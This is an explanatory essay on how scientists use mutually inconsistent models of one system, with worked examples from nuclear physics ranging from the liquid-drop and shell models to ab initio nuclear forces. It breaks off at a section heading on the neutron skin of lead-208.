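# Mutually inconsistent models of the same physical system

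## What does it mean for two models of one system to be inconsistent?

Scientists often describe the same system with several models whose assumptions cannot all be true. *Models of the Nucleus*, a paper in the philosophy of physics, describes how nuclear physicists treat the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid when they study how it splits, and as a collection of particles in separate shells when they study how it decays. Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, points out that people treat water as a continuous medium when they study how it flows or how waves travel across it, but as a collection of separate moving particles when they study how a chemical spreads through it.

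The users of these models know that the models conflict and get good predictions anyway. Philosophers of science have long argued over how this is possible and what it implies about the things the models describe. The answer also matters for recent proposals to prove AI systems safe relative to a mathematical model of the world.

### Models, target systems and regimes

A model is a simplified description, usually mathematical, that people use to predict or explain how something behaves. The thing it describes is its target system. Lisciandra and Korbmacher (2021), in *Multiple models, one explanation*, allow almost anything as a target, including an object, a phenomenon, a complex system of objects or a set of data. Models can be equations, abstract mathematical structures or computer programs.

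People can simplify a system by leaving things out, which philosophers call abstraction, or by putting in something the system does not have, which they call idealisation. Chakravartty warns that usage varies, but he draws roughly this distinction, describing idealised models as representing features in a distorted form, sometimes one that the laws of nature forbid.

A builder laying the foundations of a house ignores the colour of the soil (an abstraction) and treats the ground as flat (an idealisation, since the earth is round). The resulting error is negligible for her, because over the 20 metres of the house the earth's surface drops away from a flat plane by only about three hundredths of a millimetre. The drop is about 8 centimetres over a kilometre and nearly 8 metres over ten kilometres.

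Suppose a navigator plans a flight from Helsinki to Anchorage, which lie at nearly the same latitude, almost on opposite sides of the Arctic. If he treats the earth as flat, as an ordinary wall map shows it, he will draw a nearly straight line along that latitude and fly about 9,500 kilometres. If he treats it as a sphere, he will fly close to the North Pole and cover about 6,500 kilometres.

A model's regime is the range of conditions in which people trust it to a stated accuracy, so the regime depends on how much error they are willing to accept. If the builder can accept an error of one centimetre, she may treat the ground as flat out to about 350 metres. If she can accept only a millimetre, she has to stop at about 110 metres.

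The navigator's sphere is also an idealisation, because the real earth bulges at the equator and has mountains. When two models conflict, often both are false, though each is good enough for some purposes.

### Inconsistent, or only different in detail

Two models of the same system are inconsistent when their assumptions cannot all be true. For example, a model that treats the ground as flat is inconsistent with one that treats the earth as a sphere, because the angles of every triangle add up to exactly 180 degrees on a flat surface but to more than that on a sphere.

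Most differences between models are not inconsistencies. If a second builder adds the trees to the plan of the plot, everything on the old plan can still be true. Chakravartty compares the situation to the courtroom oath to tell the truth and the whole truth, since a witness can do the first without the second. Someone who correctly describes the front of a house does not contradict a neighbour who describes the back. Lisciandra and Korbmacher also allow for such differences, citing the philosopher Margaret Morrison's work on turbulent fluids, where different models make different but basically compatible assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) calls such models "complementary" and considers them unproblematic, since one can learn from all of them at once.

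It is easy to misjudge whether two models are inconsistent, though, because leaving something out and setting it to zero can look identical on paper. Suppose one calculation of how a sledge slides down a hill includes friction and another does not. The two are consistent if the second is only meant to give gravity's contribution, but they contradict each other if it assumes that the hill has no friction. The equations are the same in both cases, so one has to know what the modeller is claiming about the hill.

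This is why idealisation produces inconsistent models much more than abstraction does. Two people can usually combine accounts that each leave something out, but if they both distort the same feature, they may distort it differently. Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters made this point in 2006, in a passage that Massimi quotes in her review of Stéphanie Ruphy's *Scientific Pluralism Reconsidered*. They saw such differing distortions as one situation in which a scientist might defend keeping several inconsistent approaches.

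### Different values and different mechanisms

Lisciandra and Korbmacher classify inconsistent models by where they conflict. Models are factually inconsistent when they share the same structure but start from different values. Their example comes from climate science, where researchers run a simulation repeatedly from different initial conditions. If one run starts with a patch of ocean at 15.0 degrees and another starts with it at 15.1, at most one of them has the temperature right, and the conflict carries through everything the computer calculates from there. Both runs still use the same description of how oceans and air work.

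Models are conceptually inconsistent when they differ about the mechanism itself. Two textbook explanations of why countries trade with each other are an example.

In David Ricardo's model, countries trade only because their technologies differ. Suppose workers at home need one hour to make a roll of cloth and two hours to make a barrel of wine, while workers abroad need six hours for the cloth and three for the wine. The foreign workers are slower at both, but a barrel of wine takes as much labor as two rolls of cloth at home and only half a roll abroad. Both countries therefore gain if the home country sells cloth and the foreign country sells wine.

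In the Heckscher–Ohlin model, countries have the same technology but different amounts of labour and capital. A country with many workers and few machines exports goods that take a lot of labour to make and imports goods that take a lot of capital.

The two models might well agree that the home country will export cloth. But if we take their assumptions at face value, they cannot both be right about why, because the technologies differ in one model and are the same in the other.

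Lisciandra and Korbmacher set aside a milder sort of clash as "relatively harmless". Modellers make many assumptions only to keep the mathematics manageable, and two models can conflict on these while agreeing on what they call the substantial assumptions, which describe the core causal mechanism. One can then take the shared mechanism seriously. The distinction is sensible, but it is not always obvious which assumptions are substantial. Even the line between values and mechanisms can blur. A sphere's surface approaches a flat one as its radius grows without limit, so a geometer could say that the builder and the navigator disagree about a single number, though most people would say they disagree about the shape of the world.

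### The problem of inconsistent models

Morrison gave the difficulty its usual name, the problem of inconsistent models, in work published in 2011 and 2015. Her main example is the nucleus, for which, according to Lisciandra and Korbmacher, she counted more than thirty mutually inconsistent models in current use. She also noted that these models succeed because of the assumptions that make them conflict, so nobody can remove the contradictory parts and keep the successful ones. Morrison doubted that philosophy could solve this and thought it was a problem for physics, about whether physicists' theoretical knowledge is coherent.

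Inconsistent models are most troubling for scientific realists, who hold that the best theories of science are at least approximately true and cite the success of those theories as their main evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* points out that several successful theories and models appear to contradict one another. Unless nature is also contradictory, success cannot be as reliable a sign of truth as realists thought.

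In *Perspectival modeling*, Massimi (2018) considers some realist replies before stating the problem in its strict form. One is that the rival models must be equally successful, so Ptolemy's model of the solar system does not count against Copernicus's. Another is that a model need only be approximately true, so it may be right about one aspect of its target and wrong about another. These replies resolve many conflicts. On Massimi's account, the problem remains when each model is right about an essential property of the target, part of what makes it the thing it is, and these properties exclude each other. Water, for example, would have to be by its very nature both continuous and a collection of separate particles.

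Massimi presents this inconsistency as a dilemma for the realist. If exactly one of the models represents the target accurately, we need an explanation of what the others are for. If no single model does, it is hard to see what the realist is a realist about. She sets out the argument in order to attack its demand for essential properties, which she thinks few realists need to accept.

Chakravartty considers the same difficulty as an argument for perspectivism. If water is continuous from one point of view and granular from another, and scientists often have nothing better to offer than these conflicting pictures, then perhaps people can know only how things are from some perspective. He takes the argument seriously and spends most of his article on it, but he rejects the conclusion. He says the argument shows at most a limit on what people can find out, and gives no reason to think that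 there is no fact of the matter about the water.

The problem remains even if we give up realism. Lisciandra and Korbmacher consider someone who values models only for their power to explain and does not care whether they represent anything accurately. Philosophers normally require a coherent set of statements to be consistent, so this person still has to say how models that contradict each other could supply one coherent explanation.

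Sometimes two models are inconsistent simply because scientists disagree. In the eighteenth century, some chemists held that a burning metal gives off a substance called phlogiston, and others held that it takes up oxygen. The two sides argued until one had lost, rather than agreeing to use phlogiston for some metals and oxygen for others. This kind of dispute isn't puzzling, because the inconsistency is between people, each of whom may have a consistent set of beliefs.

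But Lisciandra and Korbmacher are surely right that disagreement cannot explain every case. Often a whole community uses inconsistent models side by side, knowing that they conflict. They cite a 1938 passage on light by Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld. Light seemed to need describing as a wave for some purposes and as particles for others, and Einstein and Infeld admitted to having "two contradictory pictures of reality", neither of which was enough alone. They were not disagreeing with each other, but earlier physicists had argued over much the same two pictures. Evidently, scientists can stop arguing over two models and start using both without the models becoming any more consistent.

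The philosopher Sandra Mitchell draws a similar contrast between "competitive" and "compatible" pluralism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, competitive pluralism means that scientists tolerate rival explanations until they can identify the right one, whereas compatible pluralism means that the explanations concern different levels or parts of a complex system and can all be kept permanently. Einstein and Infeld's two pictures of light fit neither label well, because they were not proposing to wait until one picture proved right, and the pictures, as they understood them, were incompatible.

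### Explosion

Inconsistent models also pose a logical problem for anyone who wants to reason strictly from them. In classical logic, the kind mathematicians ordinarily use, a contradiction entails every statement. Logicians call this rule explosion. The builder assumes that the ground is flat and the navigator assumes that it is not, so a short derivation from their combined assumptions can prove any statement, for instance that a certain bridge will never fall.

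1. The ground is flat. (This is the builder's assumption.)
2. Either the ground is flat or the bridge will never fall. (This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true as soon as one of its halves is.)
3. The bridge will never fall. (This follows from line 2, because the navigator's assumption rules out the first half.)

This proof uses no facts about the bridge, and changing one phrase in its three lines turns it into a proof that the bridge will fall tomorrow. So proving a result from the combined assumptions of two inconsistent models teaches us nothing about whether the result is true, because the same assumptions also prove the opposite. Some logicians have designed logics in which one of the steps in this proof fails. The problem is most worrying when a proof is supposed to guarantee that an AI system is safe.

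Scientists usually avoid explosion, in which a contradiction lets them prove anything, by keeping inconsistent assumptions in separate calculations. A builder can treat the earth as flat while a navigator treats it as round. When a contradiction does enter a calculation, the damage tends to be less obvious. The biophysicist Bob Eisenberg described it in a one-paragraph note, *Inconsistent models are dangerous* (2012). The result depends on how the person calculating resolves the inconsistency, and people often make that choice without noticing. Two people then get different answers from what looks like the same model, and their disagreement can turn personal. Eisenberg offers this as a warning, not a finding, and gives no cases, but it is easy to construct one. Suppose two students have the same notes, which contain both the flat map and the round earth, and each calculates the shortest route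 from Helsinki to Anchorage. One may get 9,500 kilometres and the other 6,500, with no mistake in either student's arithmetic.

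## Why do physicists keep several models of the atomic nucleus?

An atomic nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which physicists call nucleons. The protons repel each other electrically, but a stronger attraction between nucleons, which barely reaches beyond the nearest neighbours, holds the nucleus together. In her Nobel lecture, *The shell model*, Goeppert Mayer (1963) said that to understand nuclei completely, physicists would have to learn exactly what the forces between nucleons are and then calculate the properties of every nucleus from them. Physicists have since come much closer to this, but for decades they had to rely on models.

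The physicist David Inglis wrote in *Nuclear Models* (1969) that the properties of the nucleus are elusive and "in some cases almost self-contradictory". Having more than one model is useful because one may show how some of these properties are related, while another does the same for others or for a different set of nuclei.

### The nucleus as a drop of liquid

The liquid-drop model is mostly a way of calculating binding energy, the energy it would take to pull a nucleus apart into separate nucleons. Physicists measure it in MeV, or millions of electronvolts. (Breaking a chemical bond takes a few electronvolts.) For a nucleus with Z protons, N neutrons and A nucleons in total, the semi-empirical mass formula gives the binding energy B in MeV:

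B = 15.75 A − 17.8 A^(2/3) − 0.711 Z²/A^(1/3) − 23.7 (N − Z)²/A + pairing

"Semi-empirical" means that theory supplies the form of each term and physicists choose the coefficients to fit measured nuclei. These coefficients are one common textbook set.

The first term represents the attraction between nucleons. A nucleon attracts only its near neighbours, so each nucleon in the interior contributes the same amount, however big the nucleus is. Similarly, boiling away a gram of water takes the same energy whether the water is in a bucket or a bath.

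The second term corrects for the surface, where nucleons have fewer neighbours. The drop's volume is proportional to A, so its surface area is proportional to A^(2/3). The correction is the nuclear version of surface tension, which pulls a raindrop into a sphere.

The third term is the electrical repulsion. Every proton repels every other, so the energy grows as Z². It is also inversely proportional to the distance between protons, which grows as A^(1/3).

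The last two terms have nothing to do with liquids. Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle forbids two identical particles from occupying the same quantum state. Protons and neutrons therefore fill separate sets of energy levels, and if there are many more neutrons than protons, the extra neutrons have to occupy high levels. The fourth term accounts for the energy this adds. Jensen, who shared the 1963 prize with Goeppert Mayer, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that the exclusion principle explains why stable nuclei have roughly equal numbers of protons and neutrons. In heavy nuclei, the growing repulsion between protons shifts the balance towards neutrons.

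The pairing term accounts for the fact that like nucleons tend to bind in pairs. It is 11.18/√A if Z and N are both even, −11.18/√A if both are odd, and zero otherwise.

Here is the calculation for lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons.

| Term | Calculation | MeV |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 15.75 × 208 | +3276.0 |
| Surface | 17.8 × 208^(2/3) | −624.9 |
| Repulsion | 0.711 × 82² / 208^(1/3) | −806.9 |
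| Asymmetry | 23.7 × 44² / 208 | −220.6 |
| Pairing | 11.18 / √208 | +0.8 |
| Total | | 1624.4 |
| Measured | | 1636.4 |

The liquid-drop formula's binding energy for lead-208 is wrong by less than one percent, which is impressive for five terms that cover everything from light nuclei to uranium. But the 12 MeV it misses isn't random noise. Lead-208 is much more tightly bound than a drop of its size and charge should be, whereas for uranium-238 the formula slightly overshoots, giving 1804.2 MeV against a measured 1801.7 MeV.

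The energy needed to remove one neutron shows the same thing. The formula gives 6.9 MeV for lead-208 and 5.2 MeV for lead-209, but the measured values are 7.4 and 3.9. The 126th neutron is unusually hard to remove, and the 127th is unusually easy. Nuclei show similar jumps when the number of protons or neutrons is 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126, which physicists call the magic numbers. Lead-208 has a magic number of protons (82) and of neutrons (126). Other sets of coefficients change the shortfall for lead-208 by a few MeV, but a smooth formula cannot reproduce the jumps.

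### How a drop splits

The drop model's most famous success was explaining fission. In December 1938, Otto Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner that he and Fritz Strassmann had found barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium, after bombarding uranium with neutrons. Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus might have divided in two, as a liquid drop can.

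The formula shows why this releases energy. Suppose uranium-235 absorbs a neutron and the resulting uranium-236 splits into equal halves. Together, the halves have more surface than the original drop, so the surface energy rises from 680 to 856 MeV. But the protons are split into two groups, so the repulsion energy falls from 974 to 613 MeV. The other terms hardly change. The split therefore releases about 184 MeV, close to the 200 or so that physicists measure once the fragments have finished decaying.

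In the liquid-drop model, a uranium nucleus doesn't split immediately because it has to stretch before it can divide. Stretching a spherical drop so that its long axis grows by a small fraction s raises its surface energy by a fraction 2s²/5 and lowers its electrical repulsion energy by a fraction s²/5. For uranium-236, the surface energy rises by 272s² MeV and the repulsion energy falls by only 195s² MeV, so the drop springs back. It splits only if it stretches far enough to cross an energy barrier about 6 MeV high.

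Neutron pairing also explains why slow neutrons split uranium-235 but not the more common uranium-238. A neutron that joins uranium-235 completes a pair and releases 6.5 MeV, which is enough to split the nucleus. One that joins uranium-238 stays unpaired and releases only 4.8 MeV, which is too little.

The liquid-drop model predicts that a uranium nucleus will split into equal halves, but uranium hit by slow neutrons mostly splits into unequal pieces, one with around 95 nucleons and the other with around 140.

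### The nucleus as a set of orbits

According to the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model* notes, the liquid drop model also cannot explain the spins of individual nuclei, their magnetism or the gamma rays they emit. The shell model explains many of these by replacing the separate pulls of a nucleon's neighbours with an average force that depends only on the nucleon's position. In the interior the pulls roughly cancel, and near the edge they draw the nucleon back in, so it moves like a ball in a bowl with a flat bottom and steep sides.

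Quantum mechanics allows the nucleon only certain energies in this bowl, and each energy level holds a limited number of nucleons. If the bowl were a perfect parabola, the levels would come in evenly spaced groups, which would be full at totals of 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112 nucleons. Only the first three of these are magic numbers.

In 1949 Goeppert Mayer and Jensen's group independently supplied the missing assumption, that a nucleon has lower energy when its spin points the same way as its orbital motion. This spin-orbit effect is strong in nuclei and grows with the angular momentum of the orbit, so in each higher group the level with the most angular momentum splits widely, and its lower part drops out of the group. These lower parts have 8, 10, 12 and 14 places, so the large gaps now come at 20 + 8 = 28, 40 + 10 = 50, 70 + 12 = 82 and 112 + 14 = 126.

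The shell model also predicts nuclear spins. The angular momenta of the nucleons in a full shell cancel, so a nucleus with one nucleon too many or too few should have the spin of the level where that nucleon is added or missing. Oxygen-17 has one neutron outside full shells, in a level with angular momentum 5/2 (in units of ħ), and lead-207 lacks one neutron from a level with angular momentum 1/2. Both values match the measured spins. The first excited state of oxygen-17 has spin 1/2, as expected if the odd neutron moves up to the next level.

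Inglis gives a harder test, bismuth-208, which has one proton beyond 82 and one neutron short of 126. The angular momenta of the proton and of the gap left by the missing neutron can combine in ten ways, and a calculation with a very simple force between nucleons matches the measured energies of the ten resulting states quite well. He also reports that a simple version of the model predicted the spectrum of lithium-6 before anyone observed it.

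Inglis says that the shell model often underestimates electric quadrupole moments, which measure how far the charge of a nucleus departs from a sphere. Large moments require several nucleons moving together, and calculations that let only a few nucleons move freely leave out most of this collective motion.

### Where the two pictures clash

If the nucleus is a drop of fluid in the ordinary sense, its nucleons collide constantly, so the average distance a nucleon travels between collisions is much smaller than the radius of the nucleus. The nucleons don't have paths of their own, and only their shared motion matters. If nucleons have orbits, each must cross the nucleus without being knocked off course, so the average distance between collisions must be at least about as large as the radius. The distance can't meet both conditions, which is a conceptual inconsistency in Lisciandra and Korbmacher's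 terms.

A rough estimate favours the liquid-drop model. Nuclear matter contains about 0.16 nucleons per cubic femtometre (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre), and two free nucleons at the relevant energies have a collision cross-section of at least 4 square femtometres. That makes the mean free path λ at most 1/(0.16 × 4), or about 1.6 femtometres, while the radius of lead-208 is about 7 femtometres. This suggests the shell model should fail, so its success was a puzzle. As late as 1973, Baranger, in *The present status of the nuclear shell model*, called the model the central idea of nuclear structure and added that theorists were still wondering why it works.

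The exclusion principle is a large part of the answer. If two nucleons in an undisturbed nucleus collided, they would move into two new states with the same total energy, so one could gain energy only if the other lost it. The lower states are already full, so the collision cannot happen. The nucleons can therefore travel right across the nucleus, even though they attract each other as strongly as ever. As a nucleus gains energy, more empty states come within reach, so more collisions can happen and the nucleus behaves more like a collection of colliding particles.

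Strong forces between nucleons do not imply frequent collisions, and the mass formula does not depend on them. Its volume and surface terms follow from a short-range attraction and a constant density, which nucleons in orbits can also have. Physicists can therefore keep the formula without treating the nucleus as a fluid of colliding nucleons.

### Rotating, clustered and cloudy nuclei

In his Nobel lecture, *Elementary Modes of Excitation in the Nucleus*, Mottelson (1975) recalled that when he arrived in Copenhagen in 1950, physicists knew that some phenomena came from independently moving nucleons and that others, such as fission and the large quadrupole moments, clearly involved the whole nucleus.

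James Rainwater had just found a link between the shell and drop models. According to Europhysics News (1976), a seminar on quadrupole moments gave him the idea while he was sharing an office at Columbia University with Aage Bohr. Let s again be the amount of stretch. A nucleon outside the full shells can line up its orbit with a stretched nucleus, which lowers its energy in proportion to s. The rest of the nucleus behaves like a drop, and stretching it raises its energy in proportion to s². The total change in energy is −ps + qs², where p and q are positive constants. This is lowest at s = p/2q, so one such nucleon will deform the drop a little, however stiff it is.

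Bohr developed this into a general theory in 1951. The *Award ceremony speech* for the 1975 Nobel Prize, which Bohr, Mottelson and Rainwater shared, credits him with coupling oscillations of the nuclear surface to the motion of individual nucleons. The resulting collective model predicts that nuclei can vibrate and that deformed nuclei can also rotate. The energy of a rotating nucleus should be proportional to I(I + 1), where I is its angular momentum. In uranium-238, the state with I = 2 lies 45 thousand electronvolts above the ground state, so the state with I = 4 should lie at 45 × 20/6 = 150 thousand, close to its actual energy of 148 thousand.

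The cluster model treats some nuclei as groups of smaller ones, usually helium nuclei with two protons and two neutrons each, and physicists use it mostly for light nuclei. Beryllium-8, for example, splits into two helium nuclei almost immediately. Massimi mentions that the model is used to study nucleosynthesis, the formation of elements. Stars make carbon by fusing three helium nuclei, and this process depends on an excited state of carbon-12 that resembles a loose group of three helium nuclei much more than twelve nucleons in orbits.

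Physicists use the optical model for scattering experiments, in which they fire neutrons or other particles at nuclei. It treats the nucleus as a piece of murky glass that bends the incoming wave and absorbs some of it. Scientific American's *A Model of the Nucleus* called this a "cloudy crystal ball". In a perfectly clear ball, a neutron would feel only the average force, as in the shell model, while in a black one it would collide as soon as it entered. Real nuclei are in between, and how cloudy they are depends on the neutron's energy.

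### Adding the drop to the shells

In 1967 the Soviet physicist Vilen Strutinsky found a way to put the drop and the shells into one energy formula. The obvious approach is to forget the drop and add up the energies of all the nucleons in their shell-model orbits. But this gives a bad total, partly because it counts every attraction twice, once for each nucleon involved. Strutinsky therefore used the shell model only for the difference that the bunching of levels makes:

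E = E(drop) + [sum of the nucleon energies in the actual levels − the same sum after smoothing out the levels]

The errors in the two sums are nearly the same, so they mostly cancel.

In an artificial example, there are four places at energy 2 and four more at energy 6. Smoothing might spread them out to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 7.5. Four nucleons have a total energy of 8 in either scheme. Two nucleons have a total of 4 in the bunched levels and 2 in the smooth ones, and six nucleons have 20 and 18. So bunching raises the total energy when a group is half full and leaves it unchanged when the group is full.

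The drop formula's coefficients are fitted to nuclei in general, most of which lose some binding in this way, and Strutinsky's smoothing keeps the average correction close to zero. The correction therefore gives nuclei with full shells extra binding. For lead-208 it is about 12 MeV, roughly the amount missing from the drop formula.

When the nucleus stretches, its levels move and gaps open in new places. For nuclei a little heavier than uranium, the drop's energy rises to a single low hump, and the shell correction cuts a dip into it. The barrier then has two humps, with a hollow between them where a nucleus can get stuck. Combining the models this way explained a strange form of americium-242 that neither model explains alone. Physicists at Dubna had reported this form in 1962, and it splits by itself in about a hundredth of a second.

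### Morrison's argument from the nucleus

Most physicists would probably describe this as progress, but Morrison argued in 2011 that the situation is still a mess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her count of models as over two dozen rather than more than thirty, but her argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

Morrison first has to show that the models are not successive improvements of one another. The shell model replaces the drop model's central assumption rather than adding detail to it. Idealised models can often be improved by adding detail, as when friction is added to a model of a frictionless pendulum. Reutlinger and Hartmann, in their review of Morrison's 2015 book *Reconstructing Reality*, quote her as saying that idealisation typically allows this sort of repair through "correction factors".

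Morrison next rejects perspectivism, on which the nucleus is a classical fluid from the perspective of the drop model and a quantum system from the perspective of the shell model. She replies that physicists already know the nucleus is a quantum object, so the drop model is useful but false. The shell model correctly treats the nucleus as a quantum object, but it still fails to predict much of the data. Predictive success therefore isn't a good guide to which model is true, and she concludes that perspectivism is "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism", the view that models are only tools for prediction.

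The encyclopedia points out that this assumes the nucleus has a definite structure independent of any model, which a committed perspectivist might deny. That reply seems weak to me, since hardly any nuclear physicist would deny that the nucleus has such a structure.

Strutinsky's method is a better test of Morrison's argument, because in it the shell model supplies a correction to the drop model. The drop model gets the smooth trend in the energy right, and the shell model gives the departures from that trend. This division works because the calculated energy of nucleons moving in an average force that they themselves create separates approximately into a smooth part, which has the form of the drop formula, and a small correction that depends on their energy levels. So the drop formula can be approximately true of a quantum system that is nothing like a classical drop. Morrison is right that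 the picture of a classical fluid is false, but the formula doesn't depend on that picture.

The collective model also counts against Morrison, though less clearly. Osnes, in *Aage Bohr og Ben R. Mottelson Collective Co-ordinates for Nuclear Rotations*, says that Bohr and Mottelson started from "two seemingly contradictory models", and Broglia (2016), in *40 years of the Nobel prize in physics*, calls what they did with them a "breathtaking unification". The theory describes the shape of the surface and the orbits of the nucleons together, and nothing in it requires λ to be both small and large. But the surface consists of the same nucleons that the theory describes individually, so the theory partly counts them twice, and physicists have to correct for this. Morrison could fairly count it as one more model on her list.

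Morrison's claim that the models provide little theoretical understanding is better supported. Strutinsky's formula still takes the liquid-drop coefficients from measured masses. It explains why lead-208 has 12 MeV more binding than its neighbours would suggest, but not why a nucleon deep inside any nucleus contributes about 16 MeV. Explaining that requires a calculation from the forces between nucleons. Some philosophers have answered Morrison differently, by reading the models as accounts of processes or, like Massimi, by dropping the demand for essential properties.

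## Has modern nuclear theory replaced those models with one?

Physicists can now do a version of the calculation that Goeppert Mayer hoped for in 1963. In ab initio ("from the beginning") nuclear theory, they start from the forces between nucleons and compute the properties of nuclei as heavy as uranium. This approach explains much of why the older models work, but most predictions about heavy nuclei still come from models fitted to data.

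The starting point for a theory of nuclei is partly a matter of choice. Nucleons consist of quarks and gluons, whose theory is quantum chromodynamics (QCD). At high energies the force between quarks is weak enough for physicists to calculate its effects as a series of shrinking corrections. At the low energies found in nuclei, it is too strong for this method. Bonaiti, Bacca and Tews (2026) report in *Constraining Nuclear Matter from Finite Nuclei* that direct numerical solutions of QCD take so much computing time that physicists can use them to make predictions only for single particles and systems of a few nucleons.

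Nuclear physicists therefore begin with nucleons. *What is ab initio in nuclear theory?* (2023) argues that this starting point currently has the most predictive power. It also compares the label "ab initio" to the name "Gruyère", which any cheesemaker may use, rather than the protected name "Champagne".

### Nuclear forces as an expansion

An effective field theory keeps only what matters at a chosen scale and estimates the error from what it leaves out. A builder who treats the ground as flat does the same. At a distance x from her, the earth's surface has dropped below a flat plane by x²/2R, where R is the earth's radius, plus much smaller terms in x⁴ and higher powers. She ignores all of these terms and can estimate her error from the first.

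Most ab initio calculations use chiral effective field theory, named after a symmetry of QCD. It explicitly includes nucleons and pions, the lightest particles that nucleons exchange. A pion's mass is about 140 MeV, compared with 770 and 782 MeV for the next particles that matter, the rho and omega mesons. The heavier the exchanged particle, the shorter the range of the force, which is about 1.4 femtometres for the pion and 0.26 for the rho.

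A nucleon with a momentum of 140 MeV has too long a wavelength to be sensitive to details as small as 0.26 femtometres. Physicists can therefore replace the exchange of heavy particles with contact forces, which act only when nucleons meet. The strength of each contact force is called a low-energy constant, and physicists usually fit it to experiments.

Let Q be the typical momentum of the nucleons and Λ the breakdown scale, where the omitted particles start to matter in detail. Each contribution to the force has a size of roughly (Q/Λ)^ν, where ν is a whole number that depends on the contribution's form. The table gives these sizes for two choices of Q and Λ. Symmetries rule out any contribution with ν = 1.

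| ν | New contributions | Q = 140, Λ = 770 | Q = 200, Λ = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exchange of one pion, simplest contact forces | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Exchange of two pions, more contact forces | 0.033 | 0.111 |
| 3 | Corrections to two-pion exchange, first three-nucleon forces | 0.006 | 0.037 |
| 4 | Further corrections, first four-nucleon forces | 0.001 | 0.012 |

Three-nucleon forces appear because nucleons have internal structure that the theory leaves out. The moon raises tides on the earth, and the tidal bulge slightly changes the earth's pull on a satellite. A model that treats the earth as a point can account for this only by adding a force that depends on the positions of all three bodies. Similarly, a nucleon that absorbs a pion from one neighbour can enter a short-lived excited state and then pass a pion to another neighbour. A theory without excited nucleons needs a three-nucleon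 force to account for this process. Without such forces, calculations typically give hydrogen-3 a binding energy of 8 MeV or slightly less, while the measured value is 8.5 MeV.

A physicist who stops at ν = 3 can estimate the error from the first omitted contributions, which have ν = 4. With Bonaiti and colleagues' scales of 140 and 770 MeV, these are about 0.1 percent of the leading force. That estimate is optimistic for a heavy nucleus, where the average momentum is nearer 200 MeV, and many physicists put the breakdown scale at around 600 MeV. With 200 and 600 MeV, the error is about 1.2 percent.

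The effect on the binding energy is larger, because the binding energy is the difference between two larger energies, the attraction and the kinetic energy. In lead-208 the nucleons have an average kinetic energy of around 22 MeV each, and the binding energy is 7.9 MeV per nucleon, so the attraction must supply about 30 MeV per nucleon. An error of 1.2 percent in the attraction is 0.37 MeV per nucleon, which is nearly 5 percent of the binding energy, or 77 MeV for the whole nucleus.

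This estimate assumes that the numbers multiplying the powers of Q/Λ are all close to one. It also assumes that physicists have assigned the right power to each contribution, but they still disagree about the assignments. Most use Steven Weinberg's scheme, according to Bonaiti and colleagues, but *What is ab initio in nuclear theory?* notes that the schemes in use sometimes conflict.

### From the forces to a nucleus

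Even if we knew the forces precisely, the equations for 208 nucleons would be far too hard to solve exactly. Coupled-cluster theory, one of several approximate methods, starts with a simple solution and improves it in steps.

1. Calculate the average force that the nucleons exert on each other, and put each nucleon in an orbit in that average force. This is very close to the shell model, except that the shape of the bowl follows from the nuclear forces.
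2. Let pairs of nucleons knock each other into empty orbits. This supplies about 90 percent of the energy missing from step 1.
3. Let groups of three do the same, which brings the total to about 99 percent.

The computation needed for the second step grows as the sixth power of the system's size, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 64. This is manageable, whereas the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially. Nobody has proved a limit on how much the later steps could contribute, so physicists rely on the observed pattern that these contributions shrink with each step.

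Traditional shell-model calculations treat most nucleons as an inert core, and the few outside it interact through a force that physicists fit to measured energies. Physicists can also derive this force from the nuclear forces by transforming the equations so that states with a disturbed core separate from states with an undisturbed one.

Suppose a nucleus had only two states, one with an undisturbed core at energy 0 and one with a disturbed core at energy 10, and the nuclear force mixed them with strength 1. Its exact lowest energy would be 5 − √26, or about −0.1. A model could leave out the disturbed state and still give this energy if the other state were moved from 0 to −0.1. Physicists using a traditional shell model would have found the −0.1 by fitting it to a measurement. In real nuclei, the transformation that removes the disturbed states also creates forces among three or more of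 the outer nucleons, which physicists have to approximate.

*What is ab initio in nuclear theory?* counts shell models derived in this way as ab initio. It reports that nobody has yet done the same for energy density functionals, which give a nucleus's energy in terms of its proton and neutron densities, using about a dozen fitted constants.

### Binding and rotation in neon and magnesium

Earlier physicists took binding energies from the liquid-drop model and rotational energies from the collective model. Sun, Ekström and colleagues (2024), in *Multiscale physics of atomic nuclei from first principles*, calculated both from the same nuclear forces, mainly for neon isotopes with 20 to 34 nucleons. The two energies differ greatly in size. In magnesium-34, the lowest rotational excitation energy is 0.26 percent of the binding energy.

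The calculation started from an average force with a stretched shape and used coupled-cluster theory to add the effects of pairs and triples of nucleons, which supplied most of the remaining binding. A stretched nucleus that points in a fixed direction is a mixture of states with different angular momenta, so the last step separated these states and gave the rotational energies.

The calculated binding energies were within about 3 percent of the measured values. For neon-30, 3 percent is roughly 6 MeV, several times the energy of its first rotational state. The calculated rotational energies still agree well with experiment, presumably because the states of one rotating nucleus have nearly the same structure, so most of the error cancels in the differences between their energies. For neon-34, whose rotation nobody had measured, the team predicted that the second rotational state has 3.4 ±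 0.1 times the energy of the first. The collective model's I(I + 1) rule gives 3.33.

Sun and colleagues also asked which parts of the nuclear force make nuclei rotate like this. They built a fast approximation to their calculation and tried about a million combinations of the theory's 17 low-energy constants. More than half of the variation in the ratio of the two rotational energies came from contact forces between nucleons with no orbital motion around each other. This question cannot be answered with the collective model, because it does not include nuclear forces. The test did not cover the parts of the force that have no adjustable constant.

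The calculations had some weak points. The team assigned a 10 percent truncation error to the excitation energies instead of deriving it for each nucleus. For the rotation of most of the magnesium isotopes, they used a simpler method without the pair and triple corrections. In magnesium-32, a nearly spherical shape and a stretched one came out so close in energy that they could not tell which was the ground state.

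### The neutron skin of lead-208

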